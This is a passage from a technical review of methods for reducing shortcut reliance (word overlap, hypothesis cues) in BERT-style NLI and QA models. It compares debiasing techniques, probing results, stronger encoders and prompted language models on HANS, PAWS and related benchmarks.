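$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, p^k(y \mid x)$$

Here $p^k$ is the prediction of expert $k$, and $\pi_k$ is its weight. A penalty in the loss encourages the router to send different examples to different experts, in the hope that each expert will rely on different features. At test time, the user can ignore the router and either give all experts equal weight or prepare for the worst case. The worst-case rule takes the lowest probability that any expert gives each label and chooses the label for which this minimum is highest:

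$$y^{*} = \arg\max_y \min_k p^k(y \mid x)$$

Suppose there are two labels, and nine experts give entailment a probability of 0.7 while the tenth gives it 0.05. The average is about 0.64, so weighting the experts equally picks entailment. The worst-case rule compares the lowest probability each label receives, which is 0.05 for entailment and 0.3 for the other label, so one confident expert is enough to make it reject entailment.

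The worst-case rule gains 12 points on HANS, though the untreated model's 55.2% is unusually low. It also gains 19 points on PAWS, but the resulting 55.7% is still close to guessing. Results vary widely, with standard deviations of 8.5 points on PAWS and 7.3 on ordinary QQP. Without the penalty on the router, the rule's score on HANS drops from 67.2% to 60.7%.

The method's main advantage is that the user can switch the rule off and recover ordinary accuracy. The router's penalty can be computed for new data without labels, so it may help the user decide when to switch the rule on. The penalty averaged 0.02 on the MNLI development set and 0.63 on HANS, where the router sent most examples to the same few experts. On FEVER it fell instead, from 0.14 to 0.08. The penalty may therefore signal unfamiliar data, but no threshold has been established.

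### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut may lead a model to rely more on another. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, try to prevent this by spreading the model's attention over more of the input. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the vectors of the others. The method trains two copies of BERT:

1. Train the first copy, the source, with the ordinary loss plus a squared-error term that penalises confident mistakes.
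2. Train the second copy, the target, on the correct labels and on the source's softened predictions.
3. While training the target, hide a random 10% to 20% of the attention positions, so that it cannot always depend on the same words.
4. Pull the target's remaining attention weights towards those of the source, so that it does not simply move to another strong shortcut.
5. Adjust the target's probabilities with a logistic regression for each label, to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy.

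The table compares the method with reweighting based on known overlap features.

| Training (accuracy, %) | MNLI matched | HANS | QQP, paraphrases | QQP, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 61.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 | 85.2 | 23.2 |
| Reweighting, known shortcut | 83.5 | 69.2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 89.2 | 50.6 |
| MiMu | 83.2 | 70.7 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 69.8 | 54.6 |

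MiMu keeps its accuracy on QQP, unlike the methods that reduce the weight of easy examples. On PAWS, it gains 31 points on non-paraphrases but loses 15 on paraphrases. The average of the two class accuracies rises from 54% to 62%, compared with 70% for reweighting with known features. Reweighting, the simpler method, is therefore still better on this test when overlap is the suspected shortcut.

The evidence for the central claim about several shortcuts comes from images. The language experiments do not test it, because HANS and PAWS both target word overlap. Zhao and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures in which both the background and an added watermark were clues to the label, then tested it with random backgrounds and watermarks. MiMu raised accuracy from 74.2% to 78.7%, while Just Train Twice reached 74.5%.

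## Whether the gains carry over to other shortcuts and datasets

Researchers usually test a remedy on a challenge set for the shortcut it targets. A model can improve on that set but still rely on a different shortcut, or do no better on ordinary data from another source. A smaller group of studies has tested for both problems and examined what debiasing changes inside the encoder.

### Treating two shortcuts together

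MNLI has at least two well-known shortcuts, hypothesis cues and word overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against each one alone and then against both. In the joint product of experts, the main model's probability for label $k$ is multiplied by those of both bias-only models:

$$\hat{p}_k \propto p_k\, b^{(1)}_k\, b^{(2)}_k$$

Joint focal loss averages the two bias-only probabilities for the correct label and computes each example's weight from this average. The team did not train a single classifier on all the features, because such a classifier might have learned relations between the two shortcuts.

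When only one shortcut solves an example, joint focal loss down-weights the example less than the product version does. Suppose the hypothesis cue gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, while the overlap features give each label one third. The product leaves the 0.9 unchanged, so the example is down-weighted as much as it would be with the hypothesis cue alone. Joint focal loss averages the two probabilities to 0.62, which raises the example's weight (with $\gamma = 2$) from 0.01 to 0.15.

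| Shortcut treated | Loss | MNLI mismatched (%) | Hard subset (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis cues | Product of experts | 84.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Hypothesis cues | Focal loss | 84.9 | 78.9 | 60.6 |
| Overlap | Product of experts | 84.6 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Overlap | Focal loss | 84.3 | 77.7 | 69.3 |
| Both | Product of experts | 84.4 | 78.6 | 68.0 |
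| Both | Focal loss | 84.5 | 78.4 | 69.1 |

Treating hypothesis cues alone lowered HANS accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points. The untreated model's standard deviation on HANS was 1.9 points, so the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Treating overlap alone barely improved accuracy on the hard subset. Treating both kept about 60% of the gain on the hard subset and all of the gain on HANS, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary examples.

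Ravuru and Srivastava recently tested a product of experts whose bias-only model used all the surface patterns they had confirmed BERT relies on, including overlap, negation and unusually long hypotheses. Over three runs, it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8% on HANS and from 62.1% to 71.3% on the worst of the six MNLI negation groups, while lowering overall MNLI accuracy by about one point. The published averages imply that accuracy on entailed HANS examples fell only from about 99% to 95%, so most of the gain was genuine. However, the untreated model was unusually weak, and accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap examples ranged from 37% to 75% over the three treated runs.

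The same study suggests that each shortcut may not need its own treatment. Using a bias-only model built from ten single words raised HANS accuracy to 60.5%, even though that model cannot measure overlap. He and colleagues had seen a similar effect with their hypothesis-only model. But the single-word result comes from one random seed, and HANS scores vary so much between runs that it is hard to say when gains will carry over, and unwise to count on it.

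### Other inference datasets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested transfer to other data by training BERT on SNLI and measuring its accuracy on twelve other test sets, converting the labels where necessary. Both methods improved accuracy on ten of the sets, by an average of 1.2 points with focal loss and 1.1 with the product of experts. The largest gain was 3.8 points, on the science dataset SciTail. On the other two, the matched and mismatched sets of MNLI, scores stayed level or fell by up to 0.8 points. They had expected no gain there because MNLI has much the same shortcuts as SNLI.

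These figures are an optimistic estimate of transfer to an unfamiliar dataset. For nearly every target, the researchers chose the debiasing strength from seven values using that target's own labelled development set. Ordinary training has no equivalent setting, so only the debiased models benefited from the target labels. One of the ten improvements was also no better than guessing, with accuracy on DPR, a two-label test of pronoun resolution, going from 49.5% to at most 50.7%. The gains of 0.7 and 0.6 points on the GLUE diagnostic set are better evidence of transfer, because the researchers chose the strength for it on MNLI.

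In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues took models already trained on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested them on four other datasets, without tuning for any individual dataset. One model used overlap features to identify easy examples, and the others used a weak learner, a copy of BERT trained on very little data.

| Test set (accuracy, %) | Ordinary | Overlap features | Weak learner | Weak learner with annealing |
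|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| RTE | 63.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Mean | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 61.8 |

Debiasing against overlap alone helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two, whereas the weak learner helped on all four. Utama and colleagues take this as evidence that addressing several shortcuts at once is better. This is plausible, but most of the changes are around half a point, and the table doesn't include the spread between runs. Much of the weak learner's average gain of 1.1 points comes from SICK. Without SICK, the average gain is 0.4 points, or 0.7 with annealing.

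The 2026 results are less encouraging. Ravuru and Srivastava's product of experts gained 11 points on HANS, but the same models scored 80.2% on SNLI, compared with 80.1% after ordinary training. Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples an early model gets wrong, lowered SNLI accuracy to 75.4%.

The MNLI models were also tested on other tasks without further training, with labels chosen by the probability of entailment. The product of experts raised accuracy on film-review sentiment by 0.8 points and lowered it on news topics by 5.8. The sentiment gain is small and the news scores had a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, so neither change means much. There is little reason to expect a remedy for NLI shortcuts to improve accuracy on such distant tasks.

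### Reading comprehension

Question answering allows a broader test because many datasets share a format. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, trained BERT-base on one dataset and tested it on six others. They used four bias-only models: one uses only the question word (such as "when"), one is given no question, one uses only the sentence most similar to the question, and one is a small, simplified network.

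At least one of these models could answer 65% of the training questions in NaturalQuestions (NQ) and 62% of those in SQuAD. Discounting every such question would discard most of the training signal. Wu and colleagues therefore discount a question only if all four models answer it correctly, and they discount it less when a shortcut is very common in the dataset. The bias weight of an example is

$$w = \min_k \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{EM}_k}{\mathrm{EM}_{\text{teacher}}}\right)\beta_k$$

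Here $\mathrm{EM}_k$ is the exact-match score of bias-only model $k$ on the training dataset, and $\mathrm{EM}_{\text{teacher}}$ is the score of an ordinary BERT. The value $\beta_k$ is the probability that model $k$ assigns to the correct answer, or zero if the model chooses a wrong one. If a bias-only model scores 40, the teacher scores 80, and $\beta_k$ is 0.9, this model's term is 0.45. If any of the other three models gets the question wrong, the minimum is zero and the question keeps its full influence. Only 23% of NQ questions and 3% of SQuAD questions are solvable by all four.

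The main model then learns from the teacher's predictions, flattened according to $w$, as in confidence regularisation. The next table shows exact-match scores after training on NQ. The scores for single shortcuts other than overlap are derived from the differences that Wu and colleagues published.

| Training | NQ | Mean of six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 34.0 |
| Confidence regularisation, question word only | 61.1 | 35.6 |
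| Confidence regularisation, missing question only | 62.7 | 36.0 |
| Confidence regularisation, overlap only | 58.3 | 34.3 |
| Confidence regularisation, small network only | 60.8 | 35.5 |
| Confidence regularisation, all four | 65.0 | 36.4 |
| Focal loss, average of all four | 64.3 | 34.4 |

Treating all four shortcuts together gave the best result on both measures. It improved performance on NQ itself, where every version that treated a single shortcut lost accuracy. On the unseen datasets it gained 2.4 points, but treating only the shortcut that needs no question gained 2.0. Wu and colleagues conclude that modelling several shortcuts together is the key to better generalisation, but these results support a narrower claim, since the benefit of combining them is clearer on NQ than on the unseen datasets. Overlap, the most common of the four shortcuts, was also the worst one to treat alone.

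Learning from a teacher also matters. In a second version of the method, $w$ reduces the weight of each example's loss instead of flattening the teacher's predictions. This version scored 35.7 on the unseen datasets when trained on the teacher's predictions, but only about 33.8 with the original answers. The latter is slightly below ordinary training, so the weights alone did not improve transfer.

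The benefit also depends on the training and test data. When models were trained on NewsQA, where all four shortcuts work on only 1% of questions, the average change on unseen datasets was between −0.1 and +0.5 points. One of the six unseen datasets, RelationExtraction, contains the same shortcuts as NQ, and the overlap model alone answers 58% of it correctly. Debiasing changed the score there by −0.7 to +0.3 points, while the full method gained almost four points on DuoRC, where the bias-only models mostly fail. Removing a shortcut cannot be expected to help on data where the shortcut still works, which also fits the lack of transfer from SNLI to MNLI.

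### Probing the encoder for the shortcut

A model's score can improve because its encoder has stopped representing the shortcut or because it has only stopped using it. To distinguish the two, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used probes, which are small classifiers that try to recover a property of the input from a frozen encoder's vectors. Their linear probes received only the encoder's final vector for the marker token at the start of the input. From it, they had to predict whether the hypothesis contained a negation word, whether all its words occurred in the premise, or whether it was an unbroken stretch of the premise. Half of the examples in each probing dataset had the property being tested.

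Accuracy is a poor measure of such a probe, because with enough training data the probe may work out a property that the vectors express only indirectly. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. They used the "online code" that Voita and Titov (2020) describe in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*:

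1. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels at full cost. With $K$ equally likely labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits, or one bit if there are two.
2. Sender and receiver train identical probes on this block.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions make it cheap.
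4. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat the process until all $n$ labels have arrived.

The total length, with blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S = n$, is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

Compression is the code length without a probe, $n \log_2 K$, divided by the code length with the probe. It is high when the probe learns the property from few examples. With two labels, a compression of 3.2 means an average of 0.31 bits per label, and 4.9 means 0.20.

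The table shows results for BERT trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs. "Known features" means a bias-only model for overlap, and TinyBERT is the small weak learner described in the previous section.

| Training | Compression, lexical overlap | HANS non-entailed, lexical overlap (%) | Compression, subsequence | HANS non-entailed, subsequence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
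| Pre-training only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, known features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Focal loss, known features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Confidence regularisation, little data | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes overlap easier to extract than after pre-training, and every debiasing method makes it easier still. Raising the strength of focal loss increased the compression further. Nine standard probes for other properties, such as verb tense and subject number, gave nearly the same compression for debiased and ordinary models, so the encoder did not simply become more informative in general.

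The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of focal loss lowered the compression for overlap and still improved HANS accuracy. On FEVER, the compression for negation words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31, and most of the increases were close in size to the variation between runs.

Mendelson and Belinkov also report that methods with larger gains on challenge sets tend to make the shortcut easier to extract. The correlation was positive in six of their seven comparisons, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. But each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant at the 5% level. The finding that debiasing often leaves the shortcut in the encoder is therefore much better supported than the finding that more successful debiasing encodes it more strongly.

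### Why an encoded shortcut need not be a failure

A model may have to represent a feature to discount it. Noticing that the words match before checking who did what helps a model reject "The doctor paid the actor" after reading "The doctor was paid by the actor". Mendelson and Belinkov say that making a feature more extractable is not necessarily bad.

Attempts to remove the shortcut information support this view. Ravuru and Srivastava tested LEACE, a method that projects a feature's directions out of the encoder's vectors, and it evidently also removed much of the information BERT needed for the task. Accuracy fell by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. HANS accuracy rose by five points, but accuracy on entailed examples fell to 72%.

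Another possible explanation for the probing results is that focal loss turned a strong cue into evidence against its usual label, since a model has to encode a cue to use it in reverse. Mendelson and Belinkov's results cannot rule this out because they report HANS accuracy only for non-entailed examples, where such a reversal would raise accuracy even though the model still relied on the cue.

Editing the input is a more direct test of what a model uses than probing, which shows what information is available. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their editing test on debiased versions of BERT. The product of experts reduced the average effect of removing a shortcut pattern by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points over three runs. Retraining only the last layer reduced it by 62% but lowered accuracy on the worst negation group from 62% to 38%, so relying less on a shortcut doesn't guarantee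 better predictions.

The leftover information can be a problem if someone reuses the encoder for another task, because a new classifier could easily pick up the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov are more concerned about social bias, where the aim may be to keep information about a person's group out of the vectors altogether.

### Tests with a hidden shortcut

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a debiased model might turn to in a real dataset. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) avoided this problem in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by building six two-label tasks, each with two known shortcuts. Three tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences. The model has to compare their first numbers, compare the sums of their first five numbers, or decide whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three tasks are in English and test synonyms, the logic of "and"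 and "or", and the use of common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

One shortcut in each task is a single token. In the synonym task, for example, changing "hate" to "like" in the template sentence signals entailment, and changing it to "love" signals the other label. The second shortcut is an overlap between the two texts, such as matching opening phrases. The researchers debiased BERT against the token and treated the overlap as an unnoticed shortcut.

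They then measured how often the model's prediction agreed with each shortcut on data where neither shortcut predicted the label. Agreement of 50% means the shortcut has no influence. For the token, agreement was 85% to 99% after ordinary training and 47% to 50% after either reweighting or the product of experts. The table shows agreement with the hidden shortcut and accuracy on a test set that contains neither shortcut. All figures are averages over five runs.

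| Task | Hidden shortcut, ordinary (%) | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Sum | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Divisibility | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
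| Synonyms | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| Logic | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Pronouns | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.8 |

Reweighting and the product of experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks, and confidence regularisation did so in three. The shift was almost total for divisibility and pronouns. BERT could not learn these two tasks at all, so once the token no longer lowered the loss, the overlap was the only pattern left for it to learn. Ravichander and colleagues found the same behaviour in DeBERTa-large, a stronger encoder.

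A challenge set of counterexamples to the token would have hidden that the reweighted model had learned nothing about pronouns. The ordinary model followed the token 92% of the time in the pronoun task, so it would have got about 8% of the counterexamples right. The reweighted model would have got about half of them right, an apparent gain of over 40 points.

The team also removed the hidden shortcut from the data, so that the token was the only shortcut left. Debiasing with either reweighting or the product of experts then raised accuracy on the first-number task from 87% to about 95%. It did not improve accuracy on the sum, synonym and logic tasks, and accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed close to chance. Debiasing can thus help a model use an ability that a shortcut had kept it from using, but it cannot give the model an ability it lacks.

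Ravichander and colleagues also varied the training data for the synonym task. Reweighting and the product of experts worked better with more examples. Deleting every example that contained the token did worst when most examples contained it. As the researchers added wrong labels, models trained with any of these three methods relied more on the hidden shortcut, while those trained with confidence regularisation relied more on the token again.

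These tasks are much simpler than real datasets, and their shortcuts are unusually clean. On MNLI, the evidence for a shift from one shortcut to another is weak. Remedies for hypothesis cues lowered HANS accuracy by no more than chance could explain, and remedies for overlap did not lower accuracy on the hard subset. One likely reason is that BERT can learn much of MNLI properly, so it doesn't have to replace one shortcut with another. Anyone debiasing a new dataset can check for this shift by planting a second, artificial shortcut in the training data and measuring whether the remedy increases the model's reliance on it.

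Invariant risk minimisation needs no description of the shortcut. It looks for relationships that stay stable across several training environments, such as data from different sources. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on text classification with shortcuts that arose from the label itself, from a common cause, or from the selection of examples. The method rejected the shortcuts in these controlled tests, even when the environments differed little and some labels were wrong. In principle it could also reject a hidden shortcut, but only if the shortcut's strength varies between environments. If every source has the same annotation habits, the shortcut will look as stable as the relationship the model is meant to learn.

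## Stronger pre-trained models and the same remedies in generative models

The remedies so far are applied to a given encoder, which in most experiments is BERT-base. An alternative is to use a better encoder, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) tried both approaches in *Generalization in NLI*. They fine-tuned ten encoders on MNLI in the ordinary way, tested several changes to the model and the data, and evaluated everything on HANS.

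### Plain RoBERTa against treated BERT

Three of their changes failed:

- A Siamese network encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately, which makes it harder to match words between them. It scored 51% to 53% on HANS, about the same as guessing, and at most 79% on MNLI.
- Adapters are small trainable layers inside an encoder whose own weights stay fixed, which should protect what it learned in pre-training. All four encoders with adapters did worse on HANS than with ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-base, for example, scored 57% instead of 73%.
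- HEX projects the encoder's output away from that of a simple model that learns surface features. BERT-base then scored 50.6% on HANS and only 56% on MNLI, so the projection removed much of what the task needs.

Training on selected "hard" examples worked only for RoBERTa-large. The model did well on both tests when trained on about 25% of MNLI, but adding another 13% of the data undid the gain on HANS. The team found no such subset for BERT-base.

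Changing the encoder had a much larger effect. Bhargava and colleagues ran the comparison with a standard training program and with their own.

| Encoder, ordinary fine-tuning | Parameters (millions) | MNLI (%) | HANS, standard program (%) | HANS, own program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
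| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |

Size is only part of the explanation. ALBERT-base, which shares its weights between layers, has a tenth of BERT-base's parameters but does at least as well. In their survey, Du and colleagues cite evidence that compressing an encoder makes it less robust.

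The two scores for BERT-base are a reason to be cautious about results throughout the literature. Without any debiasing, the same model scored 54% with one program and 69% with the other, possibly because of different batch sizes. The higher score, an average of 16 runs, matches what reweighting, focal loss and confidence regularisation achieved in the studies described earlier.

Plain RoBERTa-base beats HEX-debiased BERT-base by more than 20 points, but HEX is a weak baseline. In the earlier comparisons, the highest score for a treated BERT-base was 72.8%, with minimax training, which is about the same as plain RoBERTa-base. Two recent studies make the comparison with stronger remedies and a single set of code. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported 65.0% for their best-performing treated BERT-base and 74.5% for plain RoBERTa-base. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, November 2026) compared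 BERT-base with DeBERTa-v3-base, a newer encoder of similar design. The scores are averages over three runs, and those for entailed examples are derived from the other two HANS columns.

| Model and training (accuracy, %) | MNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed | HANS, others | Worst of six HANS subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.6 | 59.0 | 98 | 20.0 | 5.8 |
| BERT, product of experts with overlap features | 83.3 | 69.8 | 81 | 58.5 | 38.7 |
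| DeBERTa, ordinary | 90.2 | 77.3 | 100 | 54.8 | 30.1 |

DeBERTa has a higher average score than the treated BERT, but it does not resist the shortcut better. It scores slightly lower on the non-entailed examples, and its lowest subset score is also lower. However, it reaches a similar level on non-entailed examples without losing any accuracy on entailed examples or on MNLI.

Remedies also help stronger encoders, but less than they help BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava's best method added 4.1 points to RoBERTa's HANS score, about a third of what it added to BERT's. Alavi used a language model to rewrite training examples without changing their labels, which improved BERT by four to six points and DeBERTa by two.

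A better encoder does not help with every shortcut. On CivilComments, where mentions of an identity predict toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava found that ordinary BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% and ordinary RoBERTa only 55.7%. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised both to about 72%. Pre-training teaches a model a lot about grammar, which HANS tests, but apparently doesn't teach it to separate mentions of an identity from toxicity.

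### The counterexamples already in the data

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, explain why stronger encoders do better on HANS. MNLI contains 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, about 0.2% of the training set. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because they matched examples differently.) Tu and colleagues suspected that a pre-trained encoder can learn from these few examples, while a network without pre-training cannot. They tested this by removing them:

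1. Sort MNLI's non-entailed examples by the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.
2. Remove those with the highest overlap, in increasing numbers.
3. Fine-tune each encoder on the remaining data and test it on HANS.
4. Repeat with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed.

Removing examples at random made no difference. But removing the 6.4% of the data with the highest overlap left most of the pre-trained encoders close to chance, like a BERT with randomly initialized weights (49.9%). RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Since 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 examples, the encoders must also learn from pairs whose overlap is high but incomplete. Reif and Schwartz later saw a similar collapse in RoBERTa-large when they removed counterexamples chosen in other ways. Pre-training therefore reduces the number of counterexamples a model needs, but doesn't make it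 immune to the overlap shortcut.

These examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on non-entailed pairs with high overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Stopping when ordinary validation accuracy levels off can therefore leave a model more dependent on the shortcut than necessary. With group DRO, however, long training made BERT memorise the rare groups, so it is worth tracking accuracy on held-out counterexamples during training.

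Better encoders brought almost no progress on PAWS. After training on QQP, BERT-base scored 36.1%, RoBERTa-base 42.6% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, while BERT without pre-training scored 40.6%. QQP has only 247 counterexamples, even fewer than MNLI, and PAWS is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on 11,990 examples from each challenge set, every encoder quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS.

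### Training on several datasets at once

Tu and colleagues then tried multi-task training, in which several datasets share an encoder but each has its own classification layer. The training loss is the sum of each dataset's average loss. They combined MNLI with SNLI, QQP and PAWS for the test on HANS, and QQP with MNLI, SNLI and HANS for the test on PAWS.

| Encoder and training (accuracy, %) | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
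|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, one dataset | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-base, several | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, one dataset | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, several | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 |

The method helped both encoders on PAWS, though 51.7% is still close to guessing between two labels. On HANS it helped only BERT, by 5.7 points. The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper reports the untreated model's standard deviation as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. With the larger value, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 2 to 10 points.

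The extra datasets seem to help BERT learn from the few counterexamples in QQP, so they are of little use if the target dataset has none. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered BERT's score on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI had no more effect than removing random ones. The overlap counterexamples in the other task's challenge set also seem to contribute little, since leaving out HANS lowered the score by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.6 for leaving out MNLI.

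### A shortcut learned from a few hundred examples

A small training sample contains very few counterexamples, and fine-tuning on it can make a model less robust. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, observed this in RoBERTa-large. They recast NLI as the encoder's pre-training task of filling in a hidden word. The input is the premise, a question mark, the hidden word and the hypothesis, and the model compares the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no". This needs no new classification layer, so they could test the model before fine-tuning it on 16 to 512 examples per label.

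The table shows medians over five training samples. Scramble is a challenge set for the overlap shortcut in SNLI. The QQP and PAWS scores are F1, and the others are accuracy.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| The same, lower 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
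| The same, with a penalty on weight changes | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| 512 per label, new classification layer instead of a prompt | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Fine-tuning raised scores on the ordinary tests by more than 30 points but lowered scores on all three challenge sets. On HANS pairs with lexical overlap, median accuracy rose to 100% for entailed pairs and fell below 10% for non-entailed pairs. The number of epochs made little difference, so the training examples seem to be the cause.

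The findings of Tu and colleagues could explain this. A random sample of 1,536 MNLI examples contains only about three of the 727 counterexamples. RoBERTa-large trained on all of MNLI scores 77% to 82% on HANS, so accuracy evidently falls at first and recovers once the model has seen enough counterexamples. However, this curve combines results from separate studies with different training methods, and none of them measured the whole curve in a single experiment.

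The remedy treats the problem as forgetting. It adds a penalty for moving the weights $\theta_i$ away from their pre-trained values $\theta_i^{*}$:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ increases during training so that the task loss dominates at the end. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. On PAWS and Scramble it recovered only about a third of the lost points. It helped most at around 32 examples per label. The penalty can preserve only limited robustness, because the model was only moderately robust before fine-tuning and got barely half of MNLI right.

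### Newer encoders and prompted language models

Fine-tuning still introduces shortcuts in newer encoders. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (July 2026) describes fine-tuning ModernBERT, an encoder released in December 2024, to mark the spoken English of language learners. The model's marks correlated with word count much more strongly than human marks did. A different model, used without fine-tuning, showed weaker correlations. Penalizing the influence of word count reduced the problem while accuracy stayed competitive, but a stronger penalty lowered accuracy more sharply.

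Large language models can do NLI from instructions alone. In October 2024, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested eight of them in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, with and without three solved MNLI examples in the prompt. The HANS columns below are averages over the three overlap rules.

| Model (accuracy, %) | Solved examples | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 85.6 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
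| | Three | 83.9 | 94.0 | 87.5 |
| Gemini-Pro | None | 76.2 | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| | Three | 77.9 | 95.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 56.7 | 65.2 | 60.8 |
| | Three | 61.7 | 93.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 57.7 | 68.8 | 43.1 |
| | Three | 57.8 | 99.8 | 2.8 |

GPT-4 did far better than any treated BERT, and the examples hardly affected it. GPT-3.5 predicted entailment for 52% of the HANS pairs without the examples and 85% with them. Three examples can hardly teach a correlation between overlap and entailment, so they more likely biased the model toward answering "entailment" or activated an association it already had. With the examples, accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell in five of the eight models and rose in GPT-4 and the two smaller Llama 2 models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B recovered most of their lost accuracy when the examples included written reasoning, scoring 51% and 53% on these pairs.

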